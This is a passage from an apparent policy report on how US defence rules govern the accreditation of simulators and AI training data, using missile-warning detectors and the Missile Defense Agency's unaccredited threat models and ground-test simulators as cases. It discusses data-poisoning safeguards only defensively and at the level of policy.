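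Under Manual 5000.102, the accreditation plan has to state how much uncertainty is acceptable. The validation plan has to name the quantities to compare with live data, the conditions for comparing them, and the share of the simulator's intended range that live data will cover. An official cannot accredit the simulator for conditions in which nobody has validated it.

The manual also forbids validating a simulator with the data that its developers used to create, fit or train it. Some of the tests described earlier would break this rule, including the ASSET comparison in which Young took a scene's darkest and brightest values from the same satellite data used in the comparison.

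The manual requires planners to calculate in advance how much live data they need, for example with a power analysis. Suppose that a simulator's error in plume brightness varies from one launch to the next, with a standard deviation of s, and the planners want to detect an average error of d. The number of measured launches they need is about

n = (3.24·s / d)²

The figure 3.24 gives a 90 percent chance of detecting an error of that size and a 5 percent chance of reporting an error that does not exist. If s is 15 percent, detecting an average error of 20 percent takes about 6 launches, and detecting one of 10 percent takes about 24. An agency with dozens of recordings of a missile could meet the stricter target, but it could not meet either target for a missile that has flown five times.

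Manual 5000.102 also requires validation reports to estimate both random errors, which shrink as samples accumulate, and systematic errors, which stay the same. This addresses the problem described earlier, in which a million simulated launches give a very precise detection rate that is wrong for real launches.

Validators often have no live data, and the manual gives them several options:

- They can check how strongly the results depend on uncertain inputs.
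- They can compare the simulator with a more detailed one.
- They can ask experts to review it.
- They can use well-established physics to extend live results to new conditions, as long as they estimate the added uncertainty.
- They can break the simulator into parts and validate each part and every connection between them.

The last option fits missile warning best. Validators can check a plume model against a test launch, an atmosphere model against weather satellites and a sensor model in a laboratory, but no single launch tests the connections between these models as a large attack would. Under the manual, a lack of live data may sometimes rule out accreditation, but the official makes that decision.

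These rules, the department's strictest for simulators, do not apply to a simulator that only produces training images, because those images are not official test results. If testers used the same simulator to evaluate the finished detector, the manual would apply to the evaluation but not to the training.

### Rules for AI training data

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect on the same day and covers systems that contain AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a launch detector does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the method used to train the corrupted robots.

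Manual 5000.101 divides a developer's data into four sets. One is called the "validation dataset," which is unrelated to validating a simulator.

| Dataset | Purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Real data, synthetic data or both |
| Validation | Tuning the model during development | Same population as the training data |
| Test | Measuring the trained model | May come from the same population; developers and testers share it |
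| Independent test | Evaluating performance in realistic conditions | Real data, synthetic data or both; no example in common with the other sets; testers keep it from the developers |

The manual therefore allows synthetic data in both the first and last sets. Testers could evaluate a detector on new images from the same simulator that produced its training images. Such a test would not reveal the simulator's errors and could overstate the detector's accuracy, as one did for the French radar group.

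Other parts of Manual 5000.101 reduce this risk. The independent test set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. Simulators that supplement live data in the evaluation must follow Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102, so validators should compare them with measurements. Test plans must identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and describe how the sources of the training and test data differ. A reviewer could see from the plan whether the training and test data came from one simulator, although the manual does not require a second simulator.

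The manual also covers data poisoning, which it defines as an attack that manipulates the data used to train, validate or test an AI model. Live-fire testing must include such attacks, and test plans must allow for both malicious and accidental poisoning. Each project also needs data cards, short documents that describe how people collected, processed and secured a dataset. These requirements come closer to addressing the threat described in the last two sections than anything in Instruction 5000.61. But they apply to the testing of a finished system, after the detector has already learned from its data.

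### Software and data security

The department's cybersecurity rules provide most of the protection against intruders. Manual 5000.101 directs project managers to apply the risk management framework, the department's process for approving computer systems, from the start of a project. Under the framework, the system's owner chooses protections, assessors check them, and an official grants an authority to operate if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Manual 5000.102 also requires project managers to keep stored test data and simulation results secure.

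The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that an AI system's authority to operate depend partly on whether its data is secure and free of poisoning. A later Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists Instruction 5000.61 as a governing policy, along with Instruction 5000.90, which covers cybersecurity in buying weapons and equipment.

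The most specific advice on protecting training data is in *AI Data Security*, which is guidance rather than a rule. American security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 22 May 2025, and NSA (2025) describes it as best practices and recommendations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, says that owners of national security systems and defence contractors "are encouraged to review" it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it describes three main risks and recommends controls for four phases of an AI system's life.

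All three risks apply to a launch detector. The first is the data supply chain, which for a simulator could include a contractor's plume code or ground maps from a trained network. The second is malicious modification of data. The third is drift, a gradual change in the world that makes old data misleading, such as an adversary's switch to a new propellant. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), lists resistance to tampering among the guidance's aims.

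A standard defence against modified files is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel changes the hash. If a simulator's owner stores the hashes on a separate computer when the simulator makes the images, a user can later recalculate them and find any edited file. Hashes would not have exposed fast16, because the simulator's results were already wrong when it wrote them to a file.

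### What the rules leave out

Instruction 5000.61 does not mention machine learning, AI, tampering or cyberattack. Its definition of data quality covers correctness, timeliness, accuracy, completeness, relevance and accessibility, but not protection from alteration. A correctness check would catch an edited file only if someone ran it after the edit.

The definition of intended use also fits training data poorly. The instruction lists fielding decisions and trade-off studies as examples of problems a simulator might address, and engineering measures, statistics and visualisations as examples of its output. People read and question such results, whereas most training images go straight into a network. An official who followed these examples might not realise that producing training images was a separate use that needed its own accreditation.

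Training also requires a different kind of accuracy. An engineer comparing two sensors may need only the average brightness of a plume. A network can learn from any consistent difference between missile and background, even one no engineer would think to check, such as slightly too smooth noise around each simulated plume. A simulator accurate enough for the engineer could therefore still train a network to rely on differences that don't exist in real data.

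The required records include the simulator's version, but that entry would have been accurate for every run that fast16 corrupted. Neither the instruction nor the two manuals require anyone to rerun a sample of simulations on a separate, clean computer.

### The case that the rules already cover training data

Much of this criticism depends on a narrow reading of the instruction. The instruction covers "associated data" as well as simulators, and it applies to anything that supports the department's processes, products or procedures. A missile-warning detector is a product that its training images support. The definition of intended use gives examples, but they do not exclude other uses.

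According to the department's guidebook for testing AI, Instruction 5000.61 requires verification, validation and accreditation of both AI models and the data that developers use to train and test them. The guidebook also applies the instruction to simulators that help train AI systems, even if an official has already accredited them for testing other equipment. The guidebook explains that the earlier accreditation is not enough because machine-learning models respond to fine features of the data that people and traditional software ignore.

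The broad reading also covers some tampering. Under the guidebook, data verification includes checking whether data are free from poisoning, and validation includes checking whether synthetic data are equivalent to real data in operation. Under the instruction's definition of verification, a simulator that someone has secretly altered fails because it no longer matches its developer's specification, even if nobody notices the change.

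This reading of the instruction's scope is right, and the guidebook's position is good evidence for it. But the guidebook reported in February 2025 that the department had issued no official guidance on how to comply with the instruction's data requirements, and that nobody had published procedures for checking machine-learning models under it. The guidebook itself is only advice, and it is inconsistent about simulators that make training data. It says in one passage that they "might require additional accreditation" and in another that they will need verification, validation and accreditation.

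The techniques it suggests would find large faults more easily than small ones. One is principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which the examples in a dataset differ from one another. If this gives very different results for simulated and measured images, the simulator is probably faulty. The analysis might reveal a background that was 20 percent too smooth. A faint trigger in one image in ten thousand would barely affect the result, and neither would a change of a few percent in brightness if the developer was already varying brightness by much more.

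The access controls, software inspection and monitoring in the security rules might have kept fast16 off a network or found its driver. They would do less to stop an authorised engineer from entering a false burn time, because that looks like ordinary work. Security assessors would normally examine the computers, and validators the physics. A deliberate error in the physics could escape both groups unless their duties overlap, and the rules do not clearly assign either group to check for one.

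### An example: accrediting a simulator to train a launch detector

An official could write an accreditation statement for training data under the existing instruction. In this invented example, the simulator covers five types of missile, and the statement of intended use reads:

> Simulator version 4.2 may produce labelled infrared images, as one named satellite sensor would record them, for training a neural network to detect solid-fuel missiles in powered flight above 10 km. Developers will vary each missile's brightness at random by up to 30 percent. They may not use the images to test the network, to train it to distinguish missile types, or to represent more than five missiles at once.

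The main records might then be:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria, set in advance | Average plume brightness within 10 percent of measurements; background variation within 5 percent |
| Data on foreign missiles | Estimates for all five types, validated by the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Measured data | 24 recorded launches of three types and 10,000 empty pixels, none of them used to adjust the simulator |
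| Results | Plumes 3 percent too bright on average, give or take 6; background variation 2 percent too low, give or take 1.4 |
| Limitations | No recorded launches of the other two types; no images of high cloud with the Sun low behind it |
| Decision | Accredited, with the official's name and the date; a new decision needed after any change to the code, plume data or sensor settings |

The simulator passes because even the upper end of the range for plume brightness, 9 percent, is within the limit. The five-missile limit exists because nobody has validated the simulator for a large attack. Developers of a system meant to detect such an attack would need to train it on attacks of more than five missiles, and the accrediting official would have to accept the added uncertainty or refuse accreditation.

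The official also has to decide whether to include the two missile types without recordings. Excluding them would give the network no practice on missiles it might one day have to detect. It would be better to include them, vary their brightness more widely than that of the other types, and record that the range is a judgement. The agency's approval makes the estimates official, but they are still not measurements.

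Passing these criteria shows that the simulator is reasonably accurate, not that the trained network works. For that, the developer needs measured launches that played no part in training or in checking the simulator. If the network detects all n of them, the lowest true detection rate p that is still plausible, with 95 percent confidence, is given by

pⁿ = 0.05

With 24 further launches and no misses, p is 88 percent. To support a claim of at least 95 percent, the developer would need 59 launches without a miss.

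Everything in the table fits the instruction's list of required records. To protect the data against tampering, the official would have to add entries that the instruction doesn't require: a hash of each program file and image, the seed for each run, and the result of recalculating 300 randomly chosen images on a clean computer.

### The test office after the 2025 cuts

The rules for operational tests depend on independent reviewers, and the department has cut their number. Under Manual 5000.102, DOT&E reviews validation plans for the projects on its oversight list, approves exceptions, and analyzes the simulators' results itself. Congress requires DOT&E to exist and, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), created it because of concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately.

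On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reorganisation of the Pentagon's operational test office in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found functions that were redundant, non-essential or not required by law. The order reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) gives the expected saving as $300 million a year.

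Warren asked Hegseth in June 2025 to reverse the decision. In October, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and warned that they put oversight of about $74.5 billion in public money at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, still says that the department must continuously verify, validate and accredit its simulations. It also says that DOT&E and its partners will "reexamine and overhaul" their testing policies and manuals, so Manuals 5000.101 and 5000.102 may change. According to the chapter on resources, DOT&E plans to study gaps in expertise after the recent reductions in testing staff across the department. The chapter adds that the Space Force, which operates the warning satellites, needs experienced people and money for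 several testing tasks, including accrediting threat simulations.

By July 2026 there was some evidence that the staff reductions had done harm. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported on a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, that linked the reductions to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. This finding concerns weapons in general, and there is no public evidence that the reductions have affected a missile-warning simulator.

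The cuts do not change Instruction 5000.61, which makes the armed services and agencies responsible for checking and accrediting simulators, but they make it less likely that someone independent will notice when a service does this badly. Outsiders will also find it harder to notice, because the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons testing in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

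## The Missile Defense Agency's threat models and unaccredited simulations

Missile defence provides the best public record of how accreditation works in practice. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) tests its radars, interceptors and command systems mostly against simulated attacks, and commanders and Congress rely on the results. For years it used simulators that no official had accredited for these tests, although its own policy required accreditation. Testers have since accredited most of the simulators of American equipment, but not those of newer foreign missiles.

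MDA uses these simulations to assess missile defences, and there is no public evidence that anyone trains warning models on them. But MDA's experience shows that simulations can go unaccredited when a delivery date is close, and developers of training data may face similar deadline pressure.

### How a simulated attack tests a defence

MDA's most realistic test is to launch a target missile and try to intercept it. These flight tests can't test the whole system, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018), because the system is too large and complex and because safety limits what MDA can fly. MDA therefore relies on ground tests.

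In a ground test, a separate simulator represents each radar, satellite system and interceptor battery, and a computer framework connects them. GAO and the Pentagon's test office call these simulators "models", though they are not trained networks. The test also uses some real equipment, including the command software. Testers feed a simulated attack into the framework, the radar simulators calculate what the radars would detect, and the interceptor simulators calculate whether the interceptors would hit.

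Simulation results influence what MDA delivers, how many interceptors the military keeps, and how many it would fire at each incoming missile. Small errors in several simulators can add up to a large one. Suppose a hypothetical interception has four steps (detecting the missile, tracking it, picking out the warhead and hitting it), each of which really works 90 percent of the time. If the simulators put each step at 95 percent, the simulated defence stops 81 percent of missiles (0.95⁴), while the real one stops 66 percent (0.9⁴). Assuming that each shot succeeds or fails independently, a commander who wanted a 95 percent chance of stopping each missile would fire two interceptors when three were needed.

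### What a threat model contains

The simulated attack comes from threat models, which are computer representations of foreign missiles. Each model includes the missile's trajectory and its signature, which is what infrared sensors and radars would record of it. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services' intelligence centres write a document on each missile's size, performance and signature, and the model is based on that document.

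GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), the public version of a classified report, describes how MDA uses threat models at four stages:

- In design, it combines the capabilities of a chosen set of missiles into a range of conditions that each part of the defence must handle.
- In development, it runs simulations to check that each part can handle its share.
- In testing, it and the testers choose threat models for the simulated attacks.
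- In service, the threat models are the foundation for the algorithms with which sensors and interceptors pick out a warhead from decoys and debris.

MDA uses threat models both to set a defence's requirements and to test whether it meets them. If the same error were in both sets of models, the defence would still pass the test. A launch detector has the same problem when its training and test images come from one simulator.

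The last use is the closest the public record comes to showing that simulated missiles shape software that classifies real objects. GAO's description would fit either hand-written rules or a trained network. Either way, a wrong assumption about a warhead's signature could make the software choose the wrong object.

### How a 1 percent error in speed shifts the range

A trajectory depends heavily on the missile's speed when its engine stops, called burnout. From then on, and ignoring the air, gravity is the only force on the missile, so it follows part of an ellipse with the centre of the Earth at one focus. The textbook equations for a spherical Earth that does not rotate are

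Q = v²·R / μ

tan(Ψ/2) = Q·sin γ·cos γ / (1 − Q·cos² γ)

range = R·Ψ

where v is the speed at burnout, R the radius of the Earth (6,371 km) and μ the constant for the Earth's gravity (398,600 km³/s²). γ is the angle of the missile's path above the horizontal at burnout, and Ψ is the angle, in radians, between the burnout point and the landing point as seen from the centre of the Earth. For simplicity, the missile burns out at ground level.

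A missile that burns out at 7.2 km per second travels farthest if its burnout angle is 22.5 degrees. For this missile, Q is 0.829, Ψ is 90 degrees (1.571 radians) and the range is about 10,010 km. The table shows the effect of a 1 percent error in the threat model's speed when everything else is right.

| Speed at burnout | Q | Ψ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.128 km/s (1% too low) | 0.812 | 86.2° | 9,585 km |
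| 7.200 km/s | 0.829 | 90.0° | 10,010 km |
| 7.272 km/s (1% too high) | 0.845 | 94.0° | 10,455 km |

A 1 percent error in speed moves a long-range missile's landing point by about 430 or 440 km, more than 4 percent of its range. A short-range missile flies over nearly flat ground, where range grows with the square of speed, so the same error changes its range by only 2 percent, or 6 km in 300. The long-range missile is more sensitive because the ground curves away beneath it as it falls, and at 7.9 km per second it could stay in orbit.

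The angle matters much less in this case. A one-degree error shortens the range by only about 8 km, because the range changes very little near the best angle.

An analyst could easily make a 1 percent error in speed for a missile that nobody has tracked in flight. The speed an engine can give a missile is proportional to the engine's specific impulse. Overestimating specific impulse by 1 percent would raise the estimated burnout speed by slightly more than 1 percent, because the losses to gravity and drag would stay about the same. A wrong guess about the warhead's weight would have a similar effect. A good radar track of a test flight would reduce the error, but only if the missile carried a realistic payload.

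A mistaken threat model would cause problems before an attack, in testing and training. Ten minutes after burnout, the simulated missile would be roughly 40 km from the real one's position, so testers would be judging the defence against the wrong trajectory. A classifier trained on the same trajectories could also confuse two types of missile with similar burnout speeds. During a real attack, an American radar would measure the missile's actual speed, so the mistaken model would not by itself give a wrong landing point.

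### Who builds threat models and who validates them

MDA builds its own threat models from intelligence reports. Under Defense Department policy, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for validating models of foreign missiles, but GAO found in 2019 that DIA had validated none of the many threat models MDA had built since 2004.

MDA told GAO that it built its own threat models because most of the intelligence agencies' models didn't work in its simulation framework and had less detail than it needed. According to a 2018 MDA memo, a committee of intelligence officials had said they lacked the staff to produce detailed models in the numbers MDA wanted.

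The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) was short of data on threat missiles. Ballistic missile flight tests rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016, and a full report on one missile could take a year or longer. In 2018, MDA listed 119 missiles on which it wanted data. Because new reports on six countries were late, MDA made some design decisions using assessments written between 2014 and 2016.

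A lack of staff does not fully explain the missing validation. Intelligence officials told MDA that they could validate another organisation's model if they knew in detail everything that had gone into it. MDA officials considered sharing that much impractical, and said it would require intelligence analysts to sit with MDA engineers while they built the models. JASON, an expert panel, had concluded in 2010 that MDA and the intelligence agencies needed to work that closely.

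MDA and the intelligence agencies also disagreed about who should choose the threats. MDA told GAO that it had the authority to decide which threats each part of the defence must handle and did not support seeking the agencies' agreement. Its argument was reasonable, because a developer should also prepare for missiles that no adversary has yet flown. The intelligence officials accepted this need but said that judging what a missile could plausibly do was their speciality.

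They worried most about the engineering judgements MDA made where intelligence was incomplete, because these could make the defence look good or bad for reasons unrelated to the real missile. They also wanted MDA to keep the warnings attached to intelligence data when it put the data into a model.

GAO cited a 2008 article on another source of bias from the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that helped MDA with threat modelling. The article described pressure on modellers to fit simulated missiles to whatever defence was feasible at the time. This pressure can cause errors without any accident or sabotage. Either comparison with measured data or a reviewer with no stake in the defence passing its test could expose them. The Defense Intelligence Agency would have been such a reviewer if it had validated the threat models.

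The Defense Department agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations, including one to validate the threat models. MDA had already held 93 meetings on threat models with the intelligence agencies between 2015 and 2018. Five meetings in 2018 led to a first plan, under which MDA would use parts of the agencies' models directly and build others jointly. MDA also planned to use a few of the agencies' trajectory models in its next series of ground tests.

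### Ground tests with unaccredited simulators

The threat model is only one of the programs in a ground test. In 2018 GAO counted how many of the simulators behind three recent or planned deliveries had accreditation for operational tests. Defense News' *Is the Missile Defense Agency shooting blind on contracts* (2018) reported the results:

| Delivery | Purpose | Simulators with accreditation |
|---|---|---|
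| Enhanced Homeland Defense | Defending the United States | 30% |
| European Phased Adaptive Approach, Phase 2 | Defending Europe against medium-range missiles | 23% |
| Discrimination Improvements for Homeland Defense | Telling warheads from other objects | 14% |

These shares depend on how GAO counted. It treated all the programs that calculate gravity, the atmosphere and the shape of the Earth as one simulator. In the tests for Enhanced Homeland Defense, the testers could not accredit eight of the most important of these programs, so counting them separately would probably have given a lower share. However, testers had given many simulators a partial accreditation until 2015, when they changed to yes or no, so some simulators listed as not accredited had evidence to support them.

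A simulator without accreditation may still be accurate. But GAO described several that were not, or whose results nobody could interpret with confidence.

In 2016 the Operational Test Agency, the independent team that assesses the missile defence system, compared simulated radar tracks with real ones and found that some simulated radars performed better than the real ones. This inflated a ship's simulated ability to use another radar's tracking to fire at a missile, so the team could not accredit the simulators involved.

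Other simulators left out the cloud of debris that an interception creates. In a real attack, defenders would have to look through that debris with radar to tell whether the warhead was gone and whether to fire again. Leaving it out made that judgment too easy in the simulated battle.

In one ground test, the simulator for one part of the defence rejected the intended threat model and ran its own instead, so that part responded to a different attack from the rest of the system. The test setup did not record the data needed to confirm that every simulator was using the same threat, so this could have happened in other tests without anyone noticing. Testers could have checked for it if each simulator had logged a hash of the threat file it loaded.

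### Why MDA used them anyway

The deadline clearly took priority over accreditation in the European delivery. The president had set the date, and MDA declared the delivery ready in December 2015 although key simulators, including the one for its land-based interceptor site, had no accreditation. Since 2002 the Defense Department had let MDA put off many of the normal rules for buying weapons so that it could field defences quickly, but MDA's own policy still required accreditation for operational tests.

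GAO gave three reasons why so many simulators lacked accreditation: MDA did not supply enough evidence, some simulators did not match the real equipment, and testers could not trace the threat in a test back to the intelligence behind it. The Operational Test Agency wanted the evidence at least 60 days before a test, but its officials said MDA had never provided all of it on time. They also said that simulators without accreditation at delivery generally did not get accredited later.

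MDA officials replied that the testers had recently changed their requirements, which left too little time to meet them. That is a fair explanation for some of the gaps in 2015 to 2017, but GAO had found similar problems since 2009. According to the test office, DOT&E, the lack of accreditation had limited its use of simulation results every year from fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2016. (The US fiscal year ends in September.)

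Some of the evidence was missing because the flight tests that would have produced it had not taken place. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) found that between fiscal 2010 and 2019, MDA carried out only 37 percent of its planned flight tests on schedule. When a flight test is delayed but the delivery date stays the same, the simulator lacks the measurements that would have validated it just when the delivery depends on it most.

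Money was a smaller obstacle. MDA estimated that accrediting its existing simulators would take $99 million more than the $395.7 million it had requested for simulation from 2017 to 2022. The extra money averages $16.5 million a year, about 0.2 percent of the $8.2 billion MDA requested for 2017, so the agency could probably have found it if accreditation had been a higher priority.

Some simulators also had no clear owner. The Air Force and the Army had simulators of the equipment they operated, but MDA needed versions adapted to its own tests, and the agencies had no written agreements on who would pay to validate them. One of these was the simulator of the Space-Based Infrared System, which MDA and the testers nevertheless accredited in 2017. It is a rare public example of an accredited simulator of a warning system, though the accreditation was for judging missile defences, not for producing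 training images.

The people who relied on the tests often did not know about these gaps. The documents MDA sent to military commanders with each new delivery did not give the accreditation status of the simulators or describe how their limits affected the results. The testers had begun to brief some commands, but not Congress or much of the Defense Department.

### What improved after 2018

In April 2018 MDA's director signed an internal memo acknowledging that the agency's culture tolerated poorly vetted simulators and was too willing to accept the risk. The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendations on accreditation and said that MDA had made significant progress over the previous year.

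The testers had also been looking for a better way to accredit simulators. In *System-Level Accreditation Challenges for the Ballistic Missile Defense System Models and Simulations*, a briefing for the Operational Test Agency, Dent and Parsons (2016) wrote that the greatest difficulty was scenarios with no real event to compare with the simulation. They also warned that a small error in one part of the system could grow as the simulated battle went on.

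Dent and Parsons proposed accrediting each simulator for a narrower purpose than assessing performance against all threats in all conditions. For example, officials might accredit one to assess whether the system could defend the United States against long-range missiles from one named country. If the evidence did not support that use, they would narrow it further or leave it for a later test.

This follows the Defense Department's principle that accreditation is for a specific purpose, and it tells users more than a general approval would. But officials can narrow a purpose until the existing evidence supports accreditation, so the number of accredited simulators can rise without any of them becoming more accurate. The number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the simulators are accredited to do.

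The follow-up notes to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018) describe steady improvement. In fiscal 2021 MDA changed its process so that it could submit evidence continuously rather than by a single deadline before each test. In February 2022 the director signed a plan listing the required evidence and dates. By August 2023 the testers reported that only a few simulators still lacked accreditation. GAO has nevertheless kept its accreditation recommendation open, while the Defense Department considers it closed.

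MDA also began telling users more about its simulators. When it added a new radar in Alaska to the missile defence system in May 2025, the documents listed the checks on the simulators and described their limitations. GAO closed that recommendation. The same month, MDA provided a finished agreement with the Army on funding for simulators and said it needed no such agreements with the other services.

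### The gaps that remain

The test office's figures also improved. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2024, testers had accredited more than 90 percent of the simulators of sensors and other parts of the defence in ground tests. That is much higher than the 14 to 30 percent of 2018, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because the later one leaves out threat models.

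The simulators that still lacked accreditation included the newer threat models and models of the debris left by an interception. DOT&E concluded that the simulation of the whole system was "not adequate to conduct operational assessments". Threat models could take several years to develop.

Accreditation advanced where measured data were available. MDA owns or can observe American radars and interceptors, so it can compare their simulators with the real equipment. MDA has far fewer chances to make such comparisons for foreign missiles, and validating the debris simulators requires flights against targets with realistic payloads. A launch detector's training images would depend most on the representation of the foreign missile, where accreditation advanced least.

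In November 2023 the Army assessed a new missile-defence radar in a three-day simulated air battle, using unaccredited simulators. This broke the test plan that DOT&E had approved, and DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate, so nobody could present it as proof that the radar worked. By the Army's next assessment, the test scenarios had conditional accreditation, but problems with the simulators persisted.

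MDA had also been developing an entirely digital simulation of the complete missile defence system. Ground tests have to keep pace with real hardware, and MDA had struggled to make them handle more complex threats. A digital version would not have to, so testers could explore more variations of an attack. MDA withdrew the project's funding in fiscal 2024. DOT&E warned that without such a tool, nobody could fully assess how well the system worked.

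The warning became public in February 2025, when *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reported that the gap affected two planned interceptors. The Next Generation Interceptor would defend the United States against long-range missiles, and the Glide Phase Interceptor would attack hypersonic weapons.

The funding was not restored the following year. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2025 listed the same five main challenges as a year earlier. The first was the need for realistic, up-to-date threats for testing, and the second was the need for an adequate set of accredited simulators with known limits. The accreditation rate had risen again, but testers still lacked an accredited simulator of the Army's Patriot system and validated simulators of debris.

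To address uncertainty about foreign missiles, DOT&E recommended threat models whose properties testers can vary, so that they can explore many versions of a missile quickly. For the missile in the earlier example, testers could simulate burnout speeds from 7.1 to 7.3 km per second and see whether the defence still worked, instead of relying on a single figure.

MDA made progress on integration in fiscal 2025 by running a rehearsal before its current series of ground tests, which revealed many problems in connecting the simulators. It also received funding for a new ship to support flight tests and partial funding for a second, which removed one of DOT&E's main reasons for rejecting its test plan in December 2024.

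War has produced measurements that no test programme could. American radars tracked Iranian and Houthi missiles fired in groups at Israel, and infrared satellites contributed data. MDA analysed how its systems performed in real events, and DOT&E called this analysis highly valuable for improving software and deciding what future tests should include. These were regional attacks, so data from a large nuclear attack are still missing, but the measurements can show whether simulators handle several missiles at once.

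Those measurements can validate a simulator only if evaluators can obtain them. Patriot batteries have engaged Russian missiles in Ukraine, and Patriot is one of the systems whose simulator still lacks accreditation. DOT&E reported that it did not have access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance.
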